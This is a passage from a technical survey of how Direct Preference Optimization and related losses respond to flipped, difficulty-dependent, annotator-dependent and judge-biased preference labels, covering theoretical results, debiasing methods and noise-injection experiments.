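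DPO sometimes works well despite many flipped labels, which is surprising if flipping 12% of labels can cancel all progress at a margin of 2. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain this by analysing the first part of training instead of the optimum.

The analysis assumes two kinds of prompt and two possible one-token answers, each correct for one kind. The model represents each prompt as a unit vector with d coordinates, and training changes only the last layer. The vectors of each kind cluster around their own mean direction. The parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are, and the angle between the two mean directions is 2φ. Each of the N labels is flipped at random with probability ε.

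The theorem concerns the share of new prompts for which the model gives the wrong answer the higher implicit reward. If the clusters are far enough apart and training is short enough, this share is, with high probability, at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

for some constant c, as long as

ε ≤ ½ − C · ((2 + γ) / γ) · √(log N / N).

C depends on how well separated the clusters are and how long training lasts. The error bound does not contain ε, so the guarantee is the same for 5% flips as for 30%, as long as both rates are below the threshold. The threshold approaches one half as N grows. The result covers DPO, IPO and other losses of the same form.

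The first training step explains this. All margins are zero, so every label has the same weight, and the model moves in the direction of the difference between the mean vector of prompts labelled with one answer and the mean vector of prompts labelled with the other. Random flips mix the two groups, which on average multiplies the length of this difference by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. Chance variation in which labels are flipped changes the direction slightly, and this effect shrinks as N grows.

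The model's choice of answer depends only on the direction. If the clusters are tight and far apart, hardly any prompts lie near the boundary between them, so turning the direction slightly changes almost no answers. If the clusters overlap, the same turn makes the model misclassify many prompts. The number of labels needed then grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²). The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² also appears in the number of samples rDPO needs.

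This is consistent with the cap on the margin because Im and Li count only whether the correct answer has the higher reward. A margin that flipped labels have shrunk to a fifth of its proper size still counts as a success. Stopping training early also matters because it keeps the weights of flipped and correct labels nearly equal.

The formal version of the theorem does not cover any realistic training run. It requires cos φ to be smaller than γ / (5(γ + 2)), which is always below 0.2, so the two mean directions must be at least 157° apart. It also requires tan φ to be at most √(log N). Together, these conditions require more than 26 billion labels. The theorem also limits training time so strictly that no margin can grow beyond about 0.01 under DPO. It supports the explanation, but only experiments can show whether the pattern holds at ordinary scales.

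Im and Li first tested the theorem on simulated data with 512 coordinates, training a linear model on datasets of different sizes. With tighter clusters or a larger dataset, accuracy stayed high up to larger flip rates. As the flip rate approached 50%, accuracy fell towards one half in a nearly straight line, as the theorem predicts.

They then fine-tuned all parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, for two passes through data from Anthropic evaluations in which short answers show whether a model has a certain attitude. One dataset covered the desire to remove safety precautions, and the other covered the willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that cannot communicate. In the model's last layer, the mean vectors of the two kinds of prompt were 5.1 apart for the first dataset and 18.3 apart for the second. On the first dataset, accuracy soon began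 to fall almost linearly as the flip rate rose, while on the second it held steady up to higher flip rates.

Two datasets can differ in many ways besides separation, but a comparison of three models also links wider separation to greater tolerance of flipped labels. An instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated the prompts most widely and tolerated flips best on both datasets. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B had the narrowest separation and did worst. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and using a method designed for noisy labels if it is small.

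The tests are favourable to DPO in that all the labels in a dataset concern the same attitude. The model learns a single distinction from thousands of pairs, so the correct labels can outweigh the flipped ones. Ordinary preference data mix questions about code, medical advice and poetry. A preference that appears in only a few dozen pairs has far fewer correct labels to outweigh the flipped ones, however large the whole dataset is.

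## Mathematical analysis of errors that depend on the pair, the annotator or the judge

The audits found errors that depend on how close two responses are, on who labels them and on features such as length. As with random flips, we can find the effect of such an error on DPO by working out how it changes the recorded labels. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited labels, DPO reproduces the log-odds of whatever process produced the labels, provided that some set of rewards can match all of those log-odds.

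### Errors on close comparisons

Noise that depends on the difficulty of the pair does the least damage. Suppose labellers choose A over B with probability σ(Δr/T), where Δr is A's true reward minus B's and T is a temperature above 1. With T = 2, the better response wins 62% of comparisons at a reward gap of 1, compared with 73% at T = 1. At a gap of 5, it wins 92% rather than 99%.

The log-odds of these labels are Δr/T, so DPO learns every reward divided by T. The gaps between learned rewards still add up across comparisons, unlike those from randomly flipped labels. In the earlier example with true rewards of 7, 6, 3 and 0, flipping 20% of the labels made DPO rank the second-best response above the best. With T = 2, DPO learns rewards of 3.5, 3, 1.5 and 0, which preserves the order even between responses that no labeller compared directly.

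The trained model is then the reference model times exp(r/(Tβ)), rescaled. Training with β/T in place of β restores exp(r/β) for every response. T cannot be estimated from the labels alone, because rewards of r at a temperature of 2 produce the same labels as rewards of r/2 at a temperature of 1. But a developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best model has corrected for T without measuring it. Even after this correction, detecting a small preference takes about T² times as many labels, because the gap between a close pair's win rate and one half shrinks by a factor of about T.

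Adjusting β corrects for the labellers' temperature only if that temperature is the same across the whole dataset. If labellers judge chat at T = 1 and code at T = 3, the rewards for code shrink to a third of their size and those for chat do not, so no single β restores both. If T varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt, for example because long responses are harder to compare, the reward gap between responses A and C may no longer equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and the ranking of the responses can also change.

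### Groups with different rewards

When labellers disagree about what is good, the recorded win rate is an average over people, and DPO fits

σ(m) = average of σ(Δr_u),

where Δr_u is the reward gap for person u. DPO thus averages the probabilities of people's choices rather than their rewards. Because the logistic curve flattens out at both ends, the two averages can favour different responses.

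*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of people prefer B to A by a reward gap of 0.5, while the other 10% find B offensive and prefer A by 10.5. A's average reward is 0.6 higher, but B wins 56% of comparisons, so DPO gives B a margin of 0.24. Someone who always rejects B has the same influence on the labels whether their gap is 5 or 10.5. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports a similar pattern in training runs with GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. Opposite labels for the same pair offset each other in the loss, and the models' preferences leaned towards the majority's.

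When there are more than two responses, DPO ranks them by their average win rate against the responses in the dataset, a voting rule called the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues prove this for unlimited data in which the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution.

The Borda count can favour a response that nobody likes much. Suppose three equally large groups compare summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so DPO ranks them first. The learned margin is only 0.013, so the model would favour them only slightly. At β = 0.1, maximising average reward would instead multiply the odds of a short summary over a medium one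 by 28.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, produced a stronger compromise with losses closely related to DPO's. One simulated annotator liked iced coffee and the other liked hot coffee. The data did not record which annotator had made each choice. The trained model's output was lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator liked.

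They repeated the test with sentences. The annotators were two language models, one trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. After training on 32,768 pairs, each labelled by one of the two at random, a third model wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either annotator did. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the trained model learned to write both. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers' preferences without knowing who had given which label, but the same approach failed with the sentences.

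The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer chose to compare. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups assign these rewards:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When A and B are equally common in the data, DPO ranks B above A if C makes up 2% of responses, but A above B if C makes up 4%, even though annotators' opinions of A and B are the same in both cases. More data of the same kind would not remove this dependence on C's share.

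The same example shows a limit of the earlier result on difficulty-dependent noise. When all three responses are equally common, DPO ranks A above B at a temperature of 1 and B above A at a temperature of 2. Such noise is guaranteed to preserve the order only if all labellers share one reward.

To see how often the choice of comparisons matters, Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards that political groups assign to the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions, and the top option for 9%. Half of the affected questions required moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from one option to another. The analysis did not test a language model, but it used survey answers from people with real differences of opinion.

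### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

In the example with the offensive response, B wins 56% of comparisons. A population in which everybody prefers B by 0.24 would produce the same win rate. The average reward favours A in the divided population and B in the uniform one, but if each label comes from a different, unnamed person, the two datasets are statistically identical.

Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from any number of anonymous labels. One of their proofs starts with an arbitrary population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number γ, and adds indifferent people until the original population makes up 1/γ of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but the labels become almost indistinguishable from coin tosses.

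Two labels from the same person carry some of the missing information. If everybody prefers B by 0.24, a person who judges the pair twice picks B both times in 31% of cases. In the divided population the figure is 35%, because the same people keep choosing B. Shirali and colleagues use such repetition to estimate V, the variance of the reward gap between people, and replace DPO's predicted probability σ(m) with

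σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) · V,

where σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO corresponds to V = 0. The two labels need not concern the same pair, since a separate model learns to predict joint choices by one person and fills in the rest.

In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three groups, DPO favoured a compromise between the groups, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. But the correction is an approximation that works best when people's gaps are close to the average. For the divided population above, it would move B's margin from 0.24 to about 0.28, slightly further from the right answer.

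DPO can learn the average reward across groups exactly if the groups are equally large and a member of each group labels every pair. The developer keeps only the pairs on which all groups agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that group u chooses A are exp(Δr_u), so the odds that all groups choose A rather than all choose B are the product of these terms, exp(ΣΔr_u). The log-odds of a unanimous label therefore equal the average reward gap times the number of groups, and DPO can learn the average reward after adjusting for that number.

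Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss of this type that finds the right model must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each group instead, averaging the scores, and relabelling the data for DPO. This uses all the labels but requires the developer to know which group each labeller belongs to.

The researchers tested the unanimous-label method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on prompts and responses from Anthropic-HH, with labels from three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. DPO on anonymous labels matched the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the unanimous-label method matched it on 71.7%. For each pair, they redrew the groups' labels until all three matched, so the test does not account for the data lost when disagreements are discarded.

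All of these results take average reward as the goal. Shirali and colleagues argue that choices determine each person's rewards only up to a constant, so rules such as maximising the reward of the worst-off group are not well defined. But a person's reward gap reflects how consistently they choose, which may differ from how much the outcome matters to them. Averaging therefore gives more influence to people who choose more consistently. Shirali and colleagues regard the choice of rule as a social and policy question as well as a technical one.

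### Several criteria in one label

One labeller can face a similar conflict within a single pair. One image may be beautiful but omit half of what the prompt asked for, while the other is plain but complete, and the label records only which one won. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, argue that such labels produce conflicting gradients when DPO trains diffusion models, a common type of image generator. DPO makes the whole winning image more probable, including the qualities in which it was worse. If completeness decides the next pair, the gradient may push in the opposite direction.

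Gradients can conflict even when the labels are correct. If all labellers always weigh beauty against completeness in the same way, the weighted sum is a single reward. The labels can then follow the Bradley-Terry model, and with enough pairs DPO learns the correct trade-off. If the weights vary between labellers, DPO again trains on labels from a mixture of different rewards, which causes lasting harm.

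Liu and colleagues propose Semi-DPO, which starts training with pairs on which a committee of scoring models finds that the criteria agree. The resulting model then labels the remaining pairs for further training. Most of the gains came within two such rounds. Enlarging the committee from two models to five raised all four reported scores. Three of these scores come from models in the committee or related versions of them, so their increase is partly to be expected. The fourth, MPS, rose from 10.40 to 10.55.

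*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) objects that training only on pairs without conflicts uses data inefficiently and leaves the ambiguity in the DPO loss unresolved. Semi-DPO reuses the conflicting pairs, but it labels them with a model trained only on pairs where all criteria agree, and those pairs contain little information about how people trade one criterion against another.

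### A bonus for one feature

Suppose an AI judge adds a bonus b(x, y) to the reward of any response with a certain feature. The log-odds of its labels are Δr + Δb, so DPO learns the reward r + b. With unlimited labels, the trained model is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) + b(x, y)) / β) / Z(x).

Nothing in this formula depends on the number of labels. Collecting more of them brings the model closer to this optimum, bias included.

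A small bonus can have a large effect. If two answers are equally good and the judge adds 0.2 to the reward of the longer one, the judge picks the longer answer 55% of the time. An audit of 100 such pairs would usually miss this preference. But at β = 0.1, the bonus multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4. If the reference model produced both answers equally often, the trained model produces the longer one 88% of the time.

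DPO is meant to amplify reward gaps in this way, and a true gap of 0.2 would have the same effect. Raising β to 1 would reduce the factor to 1.2, but it would weaken all true preferences too. The bonus can also reverse the order of two answers when the longer one is worse by less than 0.2.

Corrections for random flips can make the bias worse. The robust loss rDPO compensates for flips by enlarging preferences, including preferences for length as well as for quality. The table shows the effects of rDPO and of cDPO, the label-smoothing method, at β = 0.1 with an assumed flip rate of 20%.

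| Random flips in the data | Loss | Labels for the longer answer | Learned margin | Factor by which its odds rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DPO | 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 |
| None | rDPO | 55% | 0.34 | 29 |
| None | cDPO | 55% | 0.12 | 3.3 |
| 20% | DPO | 53% | 0.12 | 3.3 |
| 20% | rDPO | 53% | 0.20 | 7.4 |

If the labels contain no random flips, rDPO raises the factor from 7.4 to about 29. If 20% of them are flipped, the flips offset part of the judge's bias, and rDPO restores it in full. cDPO reduces the factor but shrinks small true preferences just as much.

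Lowering β to compensate for difficulty-dependent noise carries a similar risk. If noise has halved the true reward gaps but not the length bonus, halving β restores the true preferences but also doubles the bonus's effect on the log-odds. At β = 0.05, the bonus multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 55.

The labels depend only on the sum r + b, so no analysis of them can separate the two terms. The developer needs outside information, such as labels from a source that does not share the bias.

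### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues turn such labels into a correction. Their debiased DPO uses a large set of pairs with labels from an AI judge and a smaller set that both people and the judge have labelled. The loss is

average DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs − weighted average, over the human-labelled pairs, of (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label).

The second average estimates how much the judge's errors distort the first. When the judge and the human agree on a pair, the two losses in the bracket are equal and the pair contributes nothing. When they disagree, the losses are −log σ(−m) and −log σ(m), which differ by m, the margin of the response that the human chose. Because m is subtracted, minimising the loss increases this margin.

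In the length example, the judge picks the longer answer 55% of the time and unbiased people pick it 50% of the time. Let m be the longer answer's margin. The slope of the average loss on the judge's labels is σ(m) − 0.55, and the correction adds 0.05 to it. The corrected slope is zero at σ(m) = 0.5, so DPO no longer learns a preference for length.

To adjust for differences between the models that wrote the two sets of responses, each human-labelled pair gets the weight

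w = (probability that the generator of the AI-labelled set writes these two responses) / (probability that the generator of the human-labelled set writes them).

In the experiments, the estimates of w came from a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart. Weighting cannot help with a type of response that never appears in the human-labelled set.

Xia and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best model under several assumptions. The human labels must follow a Bradley-Terry model, and the language model must be able to represent its reward, which must be bounded. The human-labelled responses must cover the kinds of response in the AI-labelled set. If the weights are known, the gap in reward to the best model is at most of the order of

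(v/N)^¼ + (vν/n)^¼,

where N and n are the numbers of AI-labelled and human-labelled pairs, v measures the complexity of the language model and ν is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people. The two terms are equal when n = νN. If the judge disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, the human-labelled set must therefore be a fifth as large as the AI-labelled set before it stops being the main source of error.

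The bound also has a factor of 1/ε, where ε here is the lowest probability that the reference model assigns to any response. This probability is tiny even for answers of a few sentences, so the bound is far too loose to predict the error in practice.

The assumption of a bounded reward also matters, because each disagreement contributes −wm/n to the loss, which falls without limit as m grows. A model flexible enough to memorise the human-labelled pairs could keep lowering its loss on them without learning anything about the judge's bias. rDPO has the same weakness.

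The experiments use no human labels. In one task, models completed film reviews in a positive tone, and a gold reward model supplied the target labels. In the other two, models wrote summaries and dialogue responses, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the target labels in place of people. The researchers deliberately biased the judges towards the response shown first in the review task, longer summaries in the summary task, and text to which the judge itself assigned high probability in the dialogue task. The judges agreed with the target labels on 63 to 67% of pairs, and 20% of the training pairs had target labels.

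The table shows win rates against the starting model's continuations for reviews, reference summaries for summarisation, and the chosen responses in Anthropic-HH for dialogue.

| Task and evaluator | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on target labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, gold reward model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
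| Summaries, gpt-6-luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, gpt-6-luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

Debiased DPO closed 28% to 55% of the gap between mixed and target labels. It closed the largest share on film reviews, but that task is a weak test of systematic bias because, if both continuations are independent draws from the same model, as the method assumes, a preference for the first one is unrelated to the text and acts as noise. In dialogue, the gains are within the margin of error, which is about 1.9 points for each win rate. The margins of error cover only the choice of test prompts, because each result comes from a single trained model.

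The summaries provide the best evidence. With 10% target labels, debiased DPO reached a win rate of 73.4% with Haiku as the judge, slightly higher than ordinary DPO with 30%. With 5%, it gained 2.4 points with Haiku as the judge but 0.4 with gpt-6-luna, which was not used for labelling. Setting all estimated weights to 1 lowered the win rates by about half a point, so most of the improvement came from the correction for disagreements.

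The results do not include a model trained on the target-labelled pairs alone. Comparison with such a model would show whether using the biased labels with the correction is better than discarding them.

### Failures that remain with correct labels

DPO can also fail when no label is wrong. Wills and colleagues study preferences that no set of rewards can represent. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and everyone labels according to their own ranking. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, so each of these preferences has log-odds of 0.69.

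Reward gaps around any such triangle must add up to zero, but these log-odds add up to 2.08. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, DPO's best fit is a margin of zero for each pair, so it learns nothing from the labels even though they are all honest. The log-odds for the earlier labeller who misclicks one time in ten also don't add up to zero, even though that labeller has a consistent order of preference.

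Wills and colleagues call the average squared sum over all triangles the triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. They prove that a larger language model reduces the error from limited capacity but not the error from a non-zero curl. If the rewards are bounded and no preference is close to certain, the curl also sets a lower bound on DPO's loss, however much data there is.

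The test can detect some kinds of label error but not others. Random flips and mixtures of annotators usually produce a non-zero curl. Difficulty-dependent noise with a single temperature T and a judge's bonus b for length both produce zero curl, because r/T and r + b are ordinary rewards.

Even if a suitable reward exists, the language model may be unable to represent it. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable parameter θ and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. θ starts at zero, so all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 2.

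Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third. The labels correctly favour the first, so DPO raises θ. But a higher θ also makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely. At β = 1, its probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward drops to 1.85. If nearly all comparisons were between the first two responses, θ would fall instead and the average reward would rise to 2.20. As with the mixed groups of annotators, the outcome depends on which responses the labellers compare.

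RLHF would avoid this failure if its reward model learned all three rewards correctly, because it would then select θ by its effect on the average reward. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each training response an adjustable offset δ and replaces the margin m with m + δ_c − δ_r, where c and r mark the chosen and rejected responses. A penalty keeps the offsets close to values that would not change the model RLHF produces. The offsets can account for the part of the reward that the language model cannot represent.

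Llama-3.1-8B answered 25% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, before training on UltraFeedback, 27% after training with DPO and 39% after training with AuxDPO. It is unclear how much of AuxDPO's gain comes from solving the problem in the example. An offset for every response can also absorb a mislabelled pair, so AuxDPO might have done better partly because errors in the UltraFeedback labels affected it less.

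*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another poor outcome that can occur with correct labels. If the reference model strongly favours the worse response, the trained model may still favour it. A reward gap of 1 at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by 7.4, which is not enough if the reference model produces the worse one 20 times as often. The paper presents this as a flaw in DPO and adds a constraint that makes the model favour the better response. But the exact solution of the RLHF objective has the same property, because the KL penalty rewards staying close to the reference model. A low enough β would also reverse the order without changing the labels.

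## Experiments that add known errors to preference data

Experimenters add known errors to preference data to measure how much worse a model's answers become after an ordinary training run. Mathematical analysis shows only how label errors move the optimum of the DPO loss, and in real datasets nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong. Experimenters first choose a standard for the true preference, usually the scores of a gold reward model, and label every pair by it. They then corrupt a fixed share of the labels, train a model on the result and compare it with a model trained on the uncorrupted labels. Some instead flip labels in an existing human-labelled dataset, which is simpler but leaves the original errors in place.

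### Win rates at increasing noise levels

Gao and colleagues, whose table is the source of the "20 to 40% noisy" figure, ran a systematic experiment of this kind on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts, and replying to users in the helpful part of Anthropic-HH. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a family of language models from Google, on the human preference labels and used it as the gold reward model. The model they trained with DPO was a T5 with 770 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on example responses, then used it to generate eight responses to each prompt. They grouped these at random into four pairs and used the gold scores to determine which response in each pair was better.

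They corrupted the labels in three ways. Random noise flips labels at random. Stochastic noise draws labels from a Bradley-Terry model, so harder pairs are mislabelled more often, and the model's temperature controls the noise rate. Gaussian noise adds a random number to each response's gold score before comparing the two, to imitate a reward model with imperfect scores. For each type, they adjusted the strength until a given share of labels, from 5% to 50%, contradicted the gold scores. They trained five to ten models per setting and measured how often the gold model scored the trained model's response above the response from the model before DPO.

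All three types of noise lowered the win rate on both tasks. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered it by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%. The paper's abstract includes only the larger effect, a drop of up to 30 points for ten more points of noise. Without the condition that the noise rate is already above 40%, this figure makes DPO seem far more fragile than it was at moderate noise rates.

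Some of this steepness is unavoidable. At a noise rate of 50% the labels contain no information, so there is no reason to expect the trained model to beat the starting model, however well training worked at 40%. Gao and colleagues found a win rate above 50% at 45% noise and below 50% at 50% noise. If raising the noise rate from 40% to 50% lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points, the win rate at 40% noise must have been roughly 65 to 80%.

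When labels are flipped at random with probability ε, the number of labels needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)², which rises fastest as ε approaches 50%. It quadruples between flip rates of 40% and 45%, so a dataset with more than enough labels at 20% can be far too small at 45%.

The noise rate in this experiment is the share of pairs in which the response with the lower gold score wins, however small the gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the lower-scoring response should sometimes win, so this is not a rate of labelling mistakes. On the Reddit task, a temperature of 0.9 produced a 20% noise rate and a temperature of 1.25 produced 25%. If the gold scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, labels drawn at the normal temperature of 1 would count as about 21% noisy on the Reddit task and about 29% noisy on the Anthropic task, even though they satisfy the clean-label assumption exactly.

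### Stronger regularisation and filtering

Gao and colleagues tested two common remedies. The first was stronger regularisation, which further limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Raising β generally did not help, and it lowered win rates on the Reddit task under random and stochastic noise. More dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training, lowered them considerably. The result for β is consistent with the mathematical analysis, because flipped labels already shrink the margins that DPO learns, and a higher β makes the same margin change the model's probabilities less.

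Filtering worked better. The researchers kept a pair only if its better response had a Bradley-Terry win probability, computed from the gold scores, above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which requires a reward gap of at least 1.39, removed more than half of the pairs. Although they did not replace the discarded pairs, win rates rose at all noise rates on both tasks under stochastic and Gaussian noise.

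These two types of error are concentrated in close pairs. With 20% stochastic noise on the Reddit task, the chance of a wrong label is 50% for a pair with no reward gap, 18% at a gap of 1.39 and 3% at a gap of 3. Random flips affect close and clear pairs equally, so filtering left the noise rate unchanged and did not improve the models. A filtering threshold of 0.99 lowered win rates under every type of noise, because too few pairs remained.

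The filter used the same gold scores that were used to label the data and evaluate the results. A developer with access to such scores could correct every label instead of filtering. The experiment therefore shows what filtering can achieve with a perfect estimate of difficulty, but a real filter has to use a less accurate one.

### Smaller losses in other experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues found that DPO still worked fairly well on a simple task with 40% of the preference labels flipped. They trained GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters, to continue film reviews positively from the first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier served as the gold reward model, with scores up to 1. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 pairs for training.

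| Training method | Mean score after 200 steps | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO (cDPO) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Robust DPO (rDPO) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

DPO's final scores have a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.32, as expected if nearly every review scores close to either 0 or 1. About one review in eight was therefore negative. The dip at 400 steps and the later recovery suggest that a single training run can vary a good deal, so small differences between the methods mean little.

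The gap between rDPO and the other methods is large, but the test favours rDPO, partly because the researchers set the flip rate themselves and so knew it. At high flip rates, rDPO also pushes the model hard in the direction that most labels support, and this task doesn't penalise pushing too far, because an absurdly enthusiastic review can score as well as a natural one. rDPO scores close to the maximum, as does DPO trained on clean labels, so the test cannot show whether rDPO recovered all the performance lost to the flips.

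The same flips did more damage to RLHF. With an ordinary reward model, the mean score fell from 0.99 to 0.78. The robust loss raised it to 0.94 and label smoothing to 0.87, although label smoothing's DPO counterpart, cDPO, scored lower than ordinary DPO.

Chowdhury and colleagues also trained on Anthropic-HH without adding flips. They tried assumed flip rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO raised the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51% relative to the starting model, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO. The order was the same with GPT-2 Large, with gains of 24%, 22% and 18%. cDPO ranked low in all these tests, which is consistent with the finding that it shrinks margins a second time.

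DPO lost even less in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). Its flip test uses Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday goals, such as seeing a film, with step-by-step plans for each. Each pair has one plan written by a person and one by PaLM 2-L, a large Google model. An instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L estimated the probability that each plan was better, and the researchers trained the smaller PaLM 2-XS on about 60,000 pairs. The same instruction-tuned model then compared the trained model's plans with new ones from PaLM 2-L.

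The small model won 47.7% of comparisons before DPO and 83.2% after DPO without added flips. Its win rate after DPO was 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped, 81.5% with 20%, and 79.6% with 30%. The fall between 10% and 30% is about as large as chance alone could produce with 861 test prompts, and each setting had only one training run.

The paper proposes a variant of DPO that gives a pair less weight when the judge was less certain about it. It beat DPO by 1.3 to 2.2 points at every flip rate, but it already led by 2.3 points without added flips. Its advantage therefore does not appear to come from tolerating flipped labels better.

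### Poor responses and reversed pairs

A preference pair can be faulty even if its label is correct, because both responses may be useless. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pointwise noise, meaning irrelevant or incoherent responses, from pairwise noise, where the worse response is marked as better.

One experiment on pointwise noise added poor responses to the data used for fine-tuning before DPO, which made the reference model worse, and left the preference pairs unchanged. On film reviews, when all the fine-tuning data were poor, a β of 0.01 gave better results than a β of 0.1. On Anthropic-HH, the best value of β fell as the share of poor responses rose. This makes sense, because a lower β lets the trained model move further from the reference model, and there is little reason to stay close to a bad one.

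Lowering β did not undo the effect of pairwise noise. A model trained on film reviews with 40% of the pairs reversed still performed well below one trained on clean pairs. A lower β would offset part of the shrinkage that flips cause if labels were unlimited, but with limited labels it also amplifies whatever the model has learned from the particular pairs that happened to be flipped.

Wu and colleagues then flipped labels in Anthropic-HH at random and trained the open model Pythia-2.8B on the data. They measured accuracy as the share of unaltered test pairs in which the model's implicit reward was higher for the chosen response. DPO's accuracy fell from 63.6% without added flips to 61.3% at a flip rate of 20% and 55.2% at 40%. The first 20 points of noise lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and the next 20 lowered it by 6.1, so the loss accelerates here too, with a different model and measure.

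The harm is probably larger than measured, because the test labels also contain errors. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, the measured difference in accuracy is only half the true difference. In that case, DPO's true accuracy would have fallen by about 17 points rather than 8.

The paper's own method, Dr. DPO, reduces the weight of pairs whose recorded order the model assigns a low probability. With the default setting, minimising its loss over a whole dataset also minimises the average of σ(−m), the symmetric loss described earlier, so Dr. DPO needs no estimate of the flip rate. Its accuracy was 66.2% without added flips and 58.8% with 40% added flips, higher than both DPO and rDPO.

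The win rates in this experiment are harder to interpret. GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen responses in 56.7% of cases without added flips and in 61.7% when 40% of the labels were flipped. Flipping that many labels should not improve a model, so the increase may be due to chance or to some effect of the flips unrelated to learning the right preferences. The same could be true of other gaps of about five points in this comparison.

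### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Model | Measure | DPO without added noise | DPO with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | T5-Large | Win rate against the starting model | Highest | Above 50% at a noise rate of 45% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | Mean sentiment score | 0.99 | 0.88 at 40% |
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* | PaLM 2-XS | Win rate against PaLM 2-L | 83.2% | 79.6% at 30% |
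| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | Accuracy on human labels | 63.6% | 58.5% at 30%, 55.2% at 40% |

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so none can show which difference matters most. One plausible cause of their different results is how easily a model can tell good responses from bad ones. Im and Li found that DPO tolerates more flips when the two kinds of example lie far apart in the model's internal representation. The plans by people and by PaLM 2-L seem easy to separate, since a model trained with DPO correctly ranked 94% of held-out pairs of this kind. Chowdhury and colleagues removed close pairs before training, whereas Gao and colleagues paired random responses from a single model, so many of their pairs must have been nearly equal in quality.

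A model's size alone does not seem to protect it from label noise. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B using SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. They scored it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Flipping 20% of the training labels at random lowered the win rate from 34.8% to 24.6%, and the length-corrected win rate from 32.1% to 25.1%. Without flips, the length-corrected rate varied by less than three points across training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The much smaller drop on Plasma Plan came with a different loss function and much easier pairs.

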